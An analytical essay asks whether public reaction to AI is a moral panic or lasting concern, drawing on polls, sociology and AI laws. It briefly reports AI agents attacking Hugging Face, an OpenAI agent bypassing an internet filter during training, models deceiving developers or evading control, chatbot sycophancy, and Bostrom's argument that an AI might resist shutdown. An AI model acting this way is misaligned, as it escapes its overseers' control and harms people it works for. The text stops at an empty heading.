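Governments reacted within days. Indonesia and Malaysia were the first countries to block Grok (The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*). The British media regulator Ofcom opened an investigation on 12 January, and the European Union followed two weeks later. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, called sexual deepfakes "a violent, unacceptable form of degradation" (Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s X Probed by EU Over Grok’s Spread of Sexual Deepfakes*, 2026). X limited image generation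 to paying users on 8 January and then stopped Grok's public account from putting real people in bikinis.

The reaction to Grok's images had the form of a moral panic. Concern erupted within two weeks, officials unanimously condemned the images, and there was a notorious villain. But the concern was not disproportionate, because estimates of the harm were large even on cautious assumptions. Cohen denied that calling something a moral panic implies that the problem is imaginary. That distinction matters here, since critics who called the reaction a panic because it was sudden and angry would have dismissed women who were asking X to delete pictures of them.

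The outcry also faded partly because X removed much of its cause, which is different from the public losing interest. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) was still open in October, when Ofcom narrowed it to X's duties on illegal content.

### Existential concern from 2014 to 2026

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known modern case for existential concern about AI in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that engineers may one day build a system that outperforms people at almost every intellectual task. They would have to give it a goal, and specifying one that covers everything people care about is very hard. Whatever its goal, the system would be more likely to achieve it if nobody switched it off and if it controlled more resources. It might therefore resist people without hating them, and people might be unable to stop it.

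Researchers had been developing this argument for years before most of the public heard of it. The physicist Max Tegmark wrote another popular book on the subject in 2017. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) set out technical research that might reduce the danger. It also warned that people might not take the subject seriously enough if it became politicized or reminded them of science fiction. One academic interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022) said that Bostrom's and Tegmark's books contained "wonderful stories" that made the danger easy to discuss, but that this didn't mean the greatest risk lay there.

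In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, thousands of people signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. In May, leading scientists and the heads of the main AI companies signed a statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". *Big bang, low bar* describes how this concern reached the White House and Downing Street before Britain held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November. Critics objected at once, and *Nature* ran an editorial urging people to stop talking about AI doomsday.

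Governments met again in Seoul in May 2024, but then lost interest for a while. The next summit, in Paris in early 2025, was called the AI Action Summit, and the new American administration cared more about competing with China. But in October 2025 Hinton, Bengio and many others signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public supported it. Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, also signed. The employees' letter, the attack on Hugging Face and Coxon's resignation followed in 2026.

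This history lacks three of the marks of a moral panic. There has never been a consensus, because well-known experts and the American president dismiss the danger. Concern has not been very volatile either, since it fell after 2023 but didn't disappear. There was also no folk devil in 2023, when the people most likely to become one signed the statement themselves. Nobody can establish that the concern is disproportionate, because estimates of the danger are too far apart.

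Concern about existential risk from AI resembles a panic in its bursts of attention, in 2023 and again in September 2026. Both followed dramatic events, as did the surge of attention to global warming in 1988, according to Ungar. The 2026 burst also included hostility towards OpenAI and Anthropic.

An argument can last for centuries and still be wrong, as astrology shows. Researchers' revisions to the case for existential concern matter more than its age. Bostrom worried mainly about goals that programmers write down, but today's systems learn from enormous amounts of text and from feedback, so researchers now ask whether training can produce goals that nobody intended. They can partly test this on existing models, though the tests don't show how a much more powerful system would behave.

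### Whether warnings of extinction distract people

Critics often say that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI is already causing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, all through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

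The experiments randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, one group about AI as a catastrophic risk, one about its immediate harms and one about its benefits. The fourth read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter.

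Headlines about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause one by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. In every group of the June experiment, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

In the May experiment, however, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference just missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. The larger June experiment found a small, statistically insignificant rise, and given its margin of error, a fall of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely. If warnings do reduce concern about immediate harms, reading a few headlines probably has only a small effect.

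Participants in the experiments read the headlines once and answered immediately, while the public has heard such warnings for years. Rating scales also let people score every risk highly, whereas a government has limited staff and money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore accepts the result as evidence about individuals but says it leaves open whether talk of extinction affects funding and regulation. Hoes claims only that such talk does "not automatically" come at the expense of present problems, according to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*.

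Critics of warnings about AI extinction often say that such talk creates hype and investment, which then crowd out present concerns. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) looks for the causal steps missing from this argument. ChatGPT's success could explain both the investment and the fear. The paper concedes that a warning could distract people if it concerned only hypothetical systems and explicitly played down present harms.

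Extinction warnings may also be less persuasive than their critics fear. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that campaigns about existential risk had not produced lasting public mobilization. They found that messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raise concern more. The study predates the accidents of 2026, which may have made catastrophe easier to imagine.

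### Papers that call the debate a panic

Academic writers have also called the reaction to AI a moral panic. *From moral panic to pragmatic governance* (2026), an article in the journal *AI and Society*, defines a panic as talk that exaggerates a threat and amplifies it in volatile bursts. It recommends dealing with measurable problems, such as biased data and unclear responsibility, and acknowledges that the debate combines signs of panic with real problems.

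This approach works well for employment. Early estimates of how many jobs machines could do encouraged headlines about mass unemployment, but later field studies found that AI raised productivity on routine tasks, especially among less experienced workers. The article concludes that neither panic nor complacency is justified.

The article is much less convincing on extinction. It calls such fears "clearly exaggerated" but gives no estimate of the risk. It also draws an odd line between panic and pragmatism. Its examples of panic include the worry that facial recognition misidentifies people of some races, which is a documented fault, while its examples of pragmatism include similar worries accompanied by a remedy. Pointing out the fault would therefore count as panic unless the person also suggested a solution. The article also treats a focus on halting or heavily regulating AI as a feature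 of panic, but by that standard the campaign to ban leaded petrol was a panic too.

Greco and Brown, in *The Last Moral Panic* (2025), define moral panic more strictly, as collective behaviour that people intend as a correction, based on an irrational belief that exaggerates the threat from a social problem. They also think advances in AI may limit the concept's usefulness. Under their definition, critics would at least have to show that a belief is irrational before using the label, which is difficult when many specialists hold that belief.

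*The Discourse on Existential Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay from Germany's liberal Friedrich Naumann Foundation, explains the "panic" by its funding. Billionaires such as Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn have given large sums to organizations that study existential risk. Funding helps determine whose warnings politicians hear, and such donors resemble moral entrepreneurs, but this doesn't show that the warnings are false. The essay also says that the continued absence of superintelligence caused a backlash, although the alarming scenario it describes was set in 2030.

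### Both patterns at once

Scares about AI come and go while existential concern continues, which seems to fit Rohloff's picture of brief panics inside a long process. But much of this apparent mixture comes from calling several issues "AI". Someone suing over a chatbot's advice to a teenager and someone worried about superintelligence may criticize the same company but have little else in common. Hoes and Gilardi also found that people's answers about existential and immediate risks fell into separate groups.

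The issues can still affect one another. In autumn 2026 OpenAI was defending itself against claims that it had harmed children and claims that it was endangering everyone. People who believed one accusation may have found the other easier to believe, much as BSE made British shoppers more likely to doubt assurances about GM food. Nobody seems to have tested whether this happened with OpenAI.

It is harder to show that existential concern contains panics. The surge of attention in 2023 faded, but it involved little hostility and no folk devil. The surge in September 2026 involved more hostility, but much of that hostility was a response to a real attack by OpenAI's agents, and the surge was too recent to know whether it would fade. So far, existential concern has had sudden surges of attention, which are weaker evidence of panic than an exaggerated campaign against a group of people would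 be.

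## How to tell a passing panic from lasting concern

Pollsters have repeated several of their 2023 questions about AI, so anyone can check whether that year's surge of concern lasted. The alarm of September 2026 is too recent for such a check. The table lists six things researchers could measure. Its predictions are inferences from the accounts of Cohen, Beck and Ungar, who did not propose these tests.

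| Indicator | How to measure it | Moral panic | Lasting concern about a risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern a year after a peak | Repeat the same poll question and divide the later figure by the peak | Most of it has gone | Most of it remains |
| What attention follows | Compare the dates of news stories with the dates of accidents and new findings | Other stories, speeches and trials | Accidents and findings |
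| Target | Record whom each article blames, month by month | One kind of person throughout | Changes as institutions pass the blame on |
| Experts | Take a random sample of articles and count whom they quote | Police, politicians and campaigners, with experts who agree | Many specialists, who disagree |
| Permanent bodies | Count organizations, budgets and jobs some years later | A symbolic law and little else | Bodies that keep growing |
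| Reassuring evidence | Poll before and after it appears | Concern fades without it | Concern falls if people trust the evidence |

### Two panics that faded

According to Critcher, coverage of Britain's 13-month panic about mugging peaked in March 1973, when a court gave three Birmingham youths unusually long sentences for an attack five months earlier. The peak followed a judge's decision rather than a new wave of robberies, which fits the pattern for a panic in the table. A year later the panic was over, although newspapers returned to mugging later in the decade.

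The American campaign over missing children took longer to fade. It grew after the murder of Adam Walsh in 1981, and Congress responded with a national system for recording missing persons in 1982 and a national centre for missing children in 1984. Attention declined from 1985, when journalists attacked the campaigners' figures and the *Denver Post* reported that most missing children were runaways or had been taken by a parent in a custody dispute. A rule that panics last about a year would exclude this standard case, which is a reason to count from the peak of concern rather than its beginning.

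Panics may also be getting shorter. David, Rohloff and colleagues report in *The Idea of Moral Panic* that the sociologist Chris Jenks thinks people in an individualistic society soon lose interest in anything that does not affect them personally. If he is right, a panic is less likely to last a year today than it was in 1973, so a concern that does last a year is less likely to be a panic.

Critcher lists four reasons that researchers have found for the decline of panics:

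- A newer and more dramatic problem displaces the old one, especially in the media.
- A law or similar measure resolves the problem, or seems to.
- The authorities' measures reduce the problem itself.
- Counterclaims discredit the people who raised the alarm.

Of the listed reasons why panics end, only counterclaims directly address whether the fear was exaggerated, and they can be wrong, as the Reagan officials were when they called climate warnings alarmist. If the authorities reduced the problem, the problem was real. The list can also explain an ending afterwards but not predict it, and critics of panic research complain that the field lacks a coherent account of why panics end when they do.

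Some of these reasons already apply to AI. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that President Trump, who calls warnings about AI a "hoax", met technology leaders in September 2026 and said they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves. Calling the warnings a hoax is a counterclaim, and the agreement could be a symbolic resolution. If concern about AI is mostly panic, the agreement should calm many people even if the companies change nothing. In an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll in October, 33 per cent saw a high risk of human extinction from AI. The poll has no earlier reading to compare with, so it can't show whether the agreement calmed anyone.

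### Polls on AI since 2021

Our World in Data notes that comparable long-run polling on AI is rare. The longest series comes from Pew Research Center (2026), which asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more excited or more concerned. YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023) has the first reading of a question about AI causing "the end of the human race on Earth", and later readings appear in MarketingProfs, YouGov (2025) and YouGov (2026). Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports whether people think AI does more harm than good, and ONS (2026), from Britain's official statistics agency, asks people whether AI will benefit them.

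| Pollster | Answer | Readings |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | More concerned than excited | 37% (Nov 2021), 38% (Dec 2022), 52% (Aug 2023), 51% (Aug 2024), 50% (June 2025), 52% (June 2026) |
| YouGov | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% (Apr 2023), 43% (Nov 2023), 36% (Dec 2024), 37% (Mar 2025), 43% (June 2025), 45% (Apr 2026) |
| YouGov | Workers concerned that AI will cost them their job, hours or pay | 35% (July 2023), 35% (Mar 2024), 34% (Aug 2024), 35% (June 2025), 36% (Apr 2026) |
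| Gallup | AI does more harm than good | 40% (2023), 31% (2025), 39% (2026) |
| ONS | Disagree that AI will benefit them | 14% (Nov 2023), 20% (Aug 2025), 27% (June 2026) |

Pew's figure for concern about AI rose by 14 points in the months after ChatGPT's release and has stayed between 50 and 52 per cent since, but the trend differs by age. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) shows that between 2023 and 2025 concern fell from 61 to 56 per cent among people aged 65 and over and rose from 42 to 47 per cent among adults under 30. By 2026 it had reached 55 per cent in the younger group.

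Concern about extinction fell by about a fifth between April 2023 and December 2024, then returned almost to its starting level by April 2026. Anyone who checked in December 2024 could reasonably have concluded that the scare was ending. The accidents did not cause the recovery, because concern had already recovered three months before the attack on Hugging Face. Gallup's figure also fell by about a fifth and recovered.

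Workers' fear for their own jobs has hardly changed, but more people expect AI to reduce jobs in general. The share who expected fewer job opportunities rose from 56 per cent in April 2025 to 70 per cent in March 2026 (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). Polls during the missing-children campaign also found widespread concern about a danger that people mostly thought affected others. In this respect, AI concern looks more like a panic, although a person can sensibly think that translators will lose their jobs and plumbers will not.

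### Wording and sampling

Differences in wording between polls can look like a change in opinion. In September 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 73 per cent of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, 28 points above YouGov's figure in April. Some of that gap may be a response to the summer's accidents. But YouGov asked about the end of the human race, while Quinnipiac asked whether AI "could potentially threaten" survival, which is a weaker claim. In addition, 18 per cent of YouGov's respondents chose "not sure". Quinnipiac's question cannot show whether concern lasts until Quinnipiac repeats it.

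Two polls can ask the same question and still not be directly comparable. In April 2023 YouGov asked 20,810 people its question about AI and extinction as the last of three. In April 2026 it asked 1,099 people the same question after more than two dozen others, including one about whether to trust AI with decisions on deadly force. People may also say they are very concerned because extinction would be terrible, even if they don't think it likely. Another YouGov poll in 2023 found that at least four other possible causes of extinction worried more people than AI did.

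YouGov draws its respondents from people who signed up to its panel. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) leaves out such opt-in polls because they can be badly biased. In one that it cites, 20 per cent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, whereas Pew found 3 per cent in a randomly recruited panel. All five of the randomly sampled surveys it compares found more Americans negative about AI than positive. If the bias in YouGov's panel stays roughly constant, changes in its results over time are more trustworthy than the levels themselves.

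### A worked example

The share of concern that remains is the level twelve months after a peak divided by the level at the peak. On Pew's question, concern was 52 per cent in August 2023 and 51 per cent in August 2024, so the share is 0.98.

The American drug scare of the late 1980s is a useful comparison because Goode and Ben-Yehuda count it as a moral panic. In September 1989, after President George H.W. Bush gave a televised speech on drugs, 64 per cent of Americans told a New York Times/CBS News poll that drugs were the country's most important problem. By the following August the figure was about 10 per cent, a ratio of about 0.16 to the September figure.

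The comparison is only an illustration, because the two questions measure different things. The drug question asked for a single top problem, so the figure could collapse when Iraq invaded Kuwait that August, even if nobody had become less worried about crack. Pew's question does not make respondents rank AI against other issues. When people have to rank issues, concern about AI has hardly been high enough to collapse. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27 per cent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent put AI among their two most important issues.

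The ratio also depends on how much concern existed before the peak. Pew's figure was already 38 per cent in December 2022, and we shouldn't attribute that earlier concern to a later scare. If we subtract 38 from both readings, 13 of the 14 added points remained a year later, a ratio of 0.93. Other questions give lower ratios. YouGov has no reading a year after April 2023, but its ratio after twenty months was 36 divided by 46, or 0.78. All of these are well above 0.16, though only the Pew figures cover exactly one year.

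Applying the test to the alarm of September 2026 will require waiting until September 2027 and repeating a question from autumn 2026.

### The other indicators applied to AI

News volume is a poor guide to how often something happens. In 1995 Hans Mathias Kepplinger and Johanna Habermeier found that after a spectacular accident or earthquake, newspapers reported more similar events even though these had not become more common. A study of AI coverage would therefore need a separate count of incidents, and would have to exclude articles about share prices and new products. Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz analysed thirty years of *New York Times* articles and reported in 2017 that coverage of AI had risen sharply since 2009. It was more optimistic than pessimistic, but worry about losing control of AI had grown. That worry therefore predates ChatGPT, but their data end years before its release and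 so miss the period that matters most here.

Whether coverage comes in waves or stays steady also does not separate panics from other concerns. Ragnar Lundström, whose work David and colleagues discuss, compared newspaper articles on benefit fraud in Sweden and Britain. The Swedish coverage came in waves but was mostly about the welfare system. The British coverage was steady but focused on individual cheats, who are more likely to become folk devils.

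Public opinion seems to react only modestly to events. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll reported in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 39 per cent of Americans thought AI was having a negative effect on society on 20 September 2026, up from 36 per cent in August. Between the two polls, Coxon resigned and the heads of leading companies called for a slowdown, and 69 per cent of respondents had followed the news about the slowdown. The poll had 1,277 respondents, so the three-point rise could be chance. In spring 2025, YouGov recorded a six-point rise in concern about extinction without any accident on the scale of the Hugging Face attack. People may have been responding to other coverage or to the products themselves.

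Some evidence about blame comes from ordinary people as well as insiders. In April 2026 YouGov asked who should be legally responsible if an AI system produced content that encouraged people to harm themselves. 51 per cent said both the company and the user, 23 per cent only the company and 19 per cent only the user. Blame here seems neither fixed on a single folk devil nor landing unpredictably, as in roulette. But YouGov chose the possible answers, and people can hold someone liable without feeling hostile towards them. Repeating the question would show whether blame shifts.

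Public blame that stays on one target does not prove that there was a panic. After the financial crisis of 2008, the public blamed greedy bankers for years. David and colleagues report that Cohen and Jenks were willing to count bankers among the new folk devils, while Critcher thought they were too close to power for a campaign against them to last. The bankers' recklessness had done real damage, and the crisis was also a manufactured risk in the sense used in risk society theory.

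Counting the experts who voice a concern is an unreliable way to tell whether it is a panic, because panics can involve plenty of experts too. The medical professions, for example, were among the main campaigners over missing children. For AI, the closest thing to a count is Vulpe and colleagues' list of people quoted in WIRED, but the magazine is aimed at readers who want to hear from specialists, so it probably overrepresents them. A researcher would also have to decide whether an engineer at OpenAI counts as an expert or an interested party. Recording whether the quoted experts disagree would probably be more informative.

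Governments have created permanent bodies to deal with AI. In 2023 Britain gave £100 million to a taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute that November, when the United States also announced an institute. Congress later provided up to $10 million for the American one. In 2025 Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute, and the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A researcher counting organizations would record that both survived but miss that neither name still included "safety". Budgets and job descriptions would be better evidence of whether the bodies still worked on the danger that led governments to create them.

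The last indicator can be tested only where reassuring evidence has appeared, as it did after the 2024 elections, when deepfakes did much less damage than people had predicted. In YouGov's polls, the share who were very concerned about misleading deepfakes was 58 per cent in March 2025 and 63 per cent in both June 2025 and April 2026, when it was the highest of the 15 harms listed. Either the evidence did not reach people or they had other deepfakes in mind, such as Grok's images. The test works only if the poll question and the evidence concern the same thing.

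It is hard to say what would count as reassuring evidence about extinction. Concern fell between April 2023 and December 2024, which could mean that people had noticed the absence of a catastrophe or that they had lost interest. Politics also matters. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern rose from 42 per cent of liberals in 2023 to 61 per cent in September 2026, while among conservatives it went from 45 to 44 per cent. Both groups could read about the same accidents, so at least one was probably not responding to the evidence alone. Gallup's figures on the climate show a similar divide.

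### What persistence cannot show

Concern about AI passes the twelve-month test on Pew's question, but it is recent. Pew has used identical wording only since December 2022. In 2021, it told respondents that "artificial intelligence computer programs" learn human tasks such as recognizing speech or pictures, and then asked about those programs.

That old definition points to a bigger problem, which is that AI keeps changing while the survey question stays the same. In 2021 people were presumably thinking of voice assistants, and by 2026 many of them used chatbots. Somebody who was relaxed about voice assistants and is alarmed by chatbots has formed an opinion about a new product rather than a lasting fear. A steady 52 per cent could therefore consist of several short scares about successive products. It would help to ask people what they have in mind when they answer, and to interview the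 same people every year.

Institutions can outlive the fear that created them. The American centre for missing children, founded in 1984, still exists and has since taken on the job of receiving technology companies' reports of child abuse images. That work is useful, but the centre's survival doesn't show whether 1.5 million children a year were really going missing.

An institution can outlive a fear that had little evidence behind it. In 1954, after the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham claimed that comic books were turning children into delinquents, American publishers set up the Comics Code Authority to censor their own comics. The scare soon passed, but the last publishers didn't abandon the code until 2011. In 2012 the historian Carol Tilley showed that Wertham had altered and distorted his evidence.

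## Precautionary rules and crackdowns in AI policy

Fears also lead to laws, and the two accounts predict different kinds. Cohen expected the authorities to crack down on a type of offender. If the danger comes from science and industry, as Beck argues, the natural response is to put duties on producers before anyone has proved harm. Governments have now passed enough AI laws to compare with both predictions.

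### How a crackdown escalates

In Cohen's account, the control culture first becomes "sensitised", and officials start to read minor or ambiguous conduct as a sign of the menace. A constable who would once have ignored some boys on scooters now moves them on. Once national politicians are involved, officials call for the draconian new measures that Critcher lists under Cohen's heading of "innovation". Courts take part too, and at Margate in 1964 the chairman of the magistrates called the youths in front of him "sawdust Caesars". Cohen thought that some courts refused bail as an extra punishment. Simply Psychology's *Moral Panic* describes such hearings as "degradation ceremonies", which reassure the public that somebody is acting. Heavier policing also feeds the loop of deviance amplification.

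Precautionary regulation requires the makers of a product to test it, document it or fit safeguards while the size of the danger is still uncertain. A legislature can impose these rules even if there is no offender and no one has yet been harmed.

### Four tests

Four questions help to tell these responses apart, though neither Cohen nor Beck proposed them:

- Who bears the duty? A crackdown targets a type of person, while a precautionary rule binds whoever makes or sells the product.
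- What triggers the measure? Crackdowns follow a notorious incident. Precaution can start from a plausible danger.
- Do legislators revise it as evidence comes in? Precautionary rules should loosen or tighten with the evidence, whereas a crackdown only escalates until people lose interest.
- Does it punish or prevent? A crackdown imposes penalties on offenders, and a precautionary rule requires safeguards in advance.

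Britain's Dangerous Dogs Act of 1991, the law against pit bull terriers, looks like a crackdown on all four counts. It required courts to have some dogs destroyed even though they had never bitten anyone, until Parliament relaxed the rule in 1997.

What triggers a measure is the least reliable test of whether it is a precaution or a crackdown, because sensible rules often follow disasters. In 1962 the US Congress made drug companies prove that their products worked, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. Punishment is also an ambiguous sign, since a precautionary rule needs fines to back it up. It helps to ask whether people are punished for neglecting a safeguard or only after hurting somebody.

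| Measure | Whom it binds | Main provision | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's block of ChatGPT | OpenAI | Stop processing Italians' data until it met privacy conditions | March to April 2023 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days | January 2026 |
| EU ban on sexualized AI images | Providers and users | No AI systems for making such images of real people without consent | 2 December 2026 |
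| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of the largest models | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Developers of the largest models | Similar duties, plus independent audits | Start of 2027 |
| New York's chatbot law for minors | Chatbot operators | No emotionally manipulative or sycophantic replies to minors | 1 June 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Providers and professional users of AI in fields such as hiring and policing | Risk management, records and human oversight | December 2027 and August 2028 |

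### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT came out, so the scares that followed ChatGPT could not have prompted it. The law sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and sets requirements for "high-risk" uses. Since August 2025 it has also required the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. These duties fall on producers, who can breach them without having harmed anyone.

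In July 2026 the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI. According to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, rules for uses such as hiring moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and rules for AI in regulated products such as machinery from August 2027 to August 2028. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and late national arrangements for checking products, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

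The delay only partly passes the test of whether rules are revised in response to evidence. Legislators did respond to experience of the rules' cost and of their own lateness, but they had no new evidence that the systems were safer than they had thought in 2024. A supporter of precaution could fairly object that the danger existed whether or not the standards were ready.

The guide says that the amendments rolled back nothing already in force. That seems slightly too generous, because it also says that a duty in force since February 2025, to ensure that staff understand AI, became one to take measures to support their understanding. But the same regulation gave the EU's AI Office power to demand information, run evaluations and fine the makers of general-purpose models. The Office can add daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover while a breach continues.

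### The frontier laws of three American states

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most powerful AI models, known as "frontier" models. The New York law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenues above $500 million. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) explains that buying an ordinary AI product doesn't bring a business under the law.

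These laws are the clearest case of legislating for a catastrophe that hasn't happened. The RAISE Act, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NY RAISE Act* (2026), defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from the model helping someone build a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". This last condition puts part of the existential concern about AI into law.

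The duties are light. A large developer must publish its safety framework and review it every year. It must also send the state a summary of the risks from its internal use of models every three months, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). If an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, the company has 24 hours to tell an authority such as the police. But the law doesn't make a company prove that a model is safe before releasing it. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). For the smallest company under the heaviest duties, $3 million is at most 0.6 per cent of a year's revenue, whereas the EU can fine a company up to 7 per cent for breaking one of its bans.

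Computing power is also a crude trigger for regulation. Lawyers can check it before any harm occurs, but a rule based on it could miss a dangerous smaller model and cover a very large one that is harmless.

The events of 2026 exposed a gap in the loss-of-control provision. According to Bot Mutiny, the RAISE Act treats loss of control as a critical incident if it causes death or bodily injury. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would not have met that description, although California's law has a separate provision on models that deceive their developers, which might have applied. Regulators can learn from small failures, as Wildavsky recommended, only if companies report them.

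### Sexualized images

The EU regulation that delayed the AI Act's high-risk rules also added a ban on sexualized AI images to the Act. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, which relays a Politico report, traces the ban to the outrage over Grok. Judged by what triggered it, the ban looks like a crackdown. The regulation's preamble also condemns such images as "sexual violence and abuse", which is stronger moral language than regulators use about documentation rules for hiring software.

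The provisions are more careful than the language. A provider breaks the rule in two cases:

1. It sells a system intended for making such images.
2. It sells a system that will foreseeably and reproducibly make them, without reasonable safeguards to prevent it.

Users break the rule only if they intend to make such images. The ban does not cover cartoons or pictures to which the person shown has explicitly consented. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover.

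Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped design the EU's ban on AI "nudification" apps, says in Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) that he preferred banning the technology to reprimanding platforms. In Mediafax's *UE interzice aplicațiile de „nudificare” cu inteligență artificială* (2026), the commissioner Henna Virkkunen argues that removing images after the harm, or labelling them, is not enough. Both want to prevent the harm, but it was well documented by December 2026, so the ban is ordinary prevention of a known abuse rather than a strictly precautionary rule. It also punishes people who commit the abuse deliberately.

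The United States put more weight on punishment. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes, with up to two years in prison if the victim is an adult. Platforms must remove the images within 48 hours of a complaint. The House of Representatives passed the act by 409 votes to 2. The act is as close as AI policy comes to Cohen's pattern of moral panic, with an identifiable wrongdoer, near-unanimous condemnation and new penalties. But the alarm behind it was no more exaggerated than the later alarm over Grok's images, so the law would not count as the product of a moral panic.

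### Chatbots and minors

Since late 2025, New York has required companion chatbots to remind users that they are talking to a machine and to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts. In October 2026, the governor signed a second law, for minors, that restricts deceptively human-like conversation, manipulative or sycophantic replies, and encouragement of suicide or disordered eating. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, has similar safeguards and lets people injured by a violation sue the operator.

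These measures are mixed in a different way from the image ban. They followed highly publicized deaths, but nobody has shown how often chatbots cause such deaths, so legislators were acting under uncertainty. They made companies responsible for preventing harm. The October law also names sycophancy, a tendency that researchers suspect of feeding delusions. But "sycophantic" is hard to enforce, and the law will be largely symbolic if the regulator never defines the term.

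The GUARD Act, which Senator Josh Hawley and others introduced in October 2025, would go further and ban AI companions for minors. A ban removes any benefit along with the danger, so it needs stronger evidence than a duty to detect suicidal messages does.

### Italy's block of ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority announced that it was ordering OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI cut off access to ChatGPT in the country. The authority cited a fault that had exposed some users' chat titles and payment details on 20 March, OpenAI's failure to show a legal basis for collecting so much personal data, and the lack of age checks. These reasons were narrow, although the timing suggests panic, since the order came four months after ChatGPT's release and nine days after the open letter calling for a pause.

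The authority published conditions for lifting the order. OpenAI added privacy notices, a way for people to object to the use of their data and an age question, and service resumed on 28 April. The authority imposed the order on the producer and withdrew it once the producer complied, which is very different from the escalating control culture Cohen described. Blocking a whole service over a privacy notice may still have been disproportionate.

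### Pauses and promises

Companies also restricted themselves in 2026. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company stopped external tests of its models' hacking ability and paused riskier kinds of training for several weeks. In September an OpenAI agent got around a filter on its internet access during training. OpenAI then announced a wider pause covering its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

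These pauses put the burden on the producer and aim at prevention, but each followed an accident. Anthropic had made a more precautionary promise, to stop development if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, but dropped it in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This makes sense for a single company, because a pause that lets a less careful rival take the lead may not make anyone safer. But it also means that the commitment lapses in a close race, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

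The White House accord of 29 September 2026 might have dealt with that problem, since Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI all signed it. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. President Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. It passes the first test and, nominally, the fourth. But without penalties or published audits, the public can't tell whether it prevents anything.

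### Opposition

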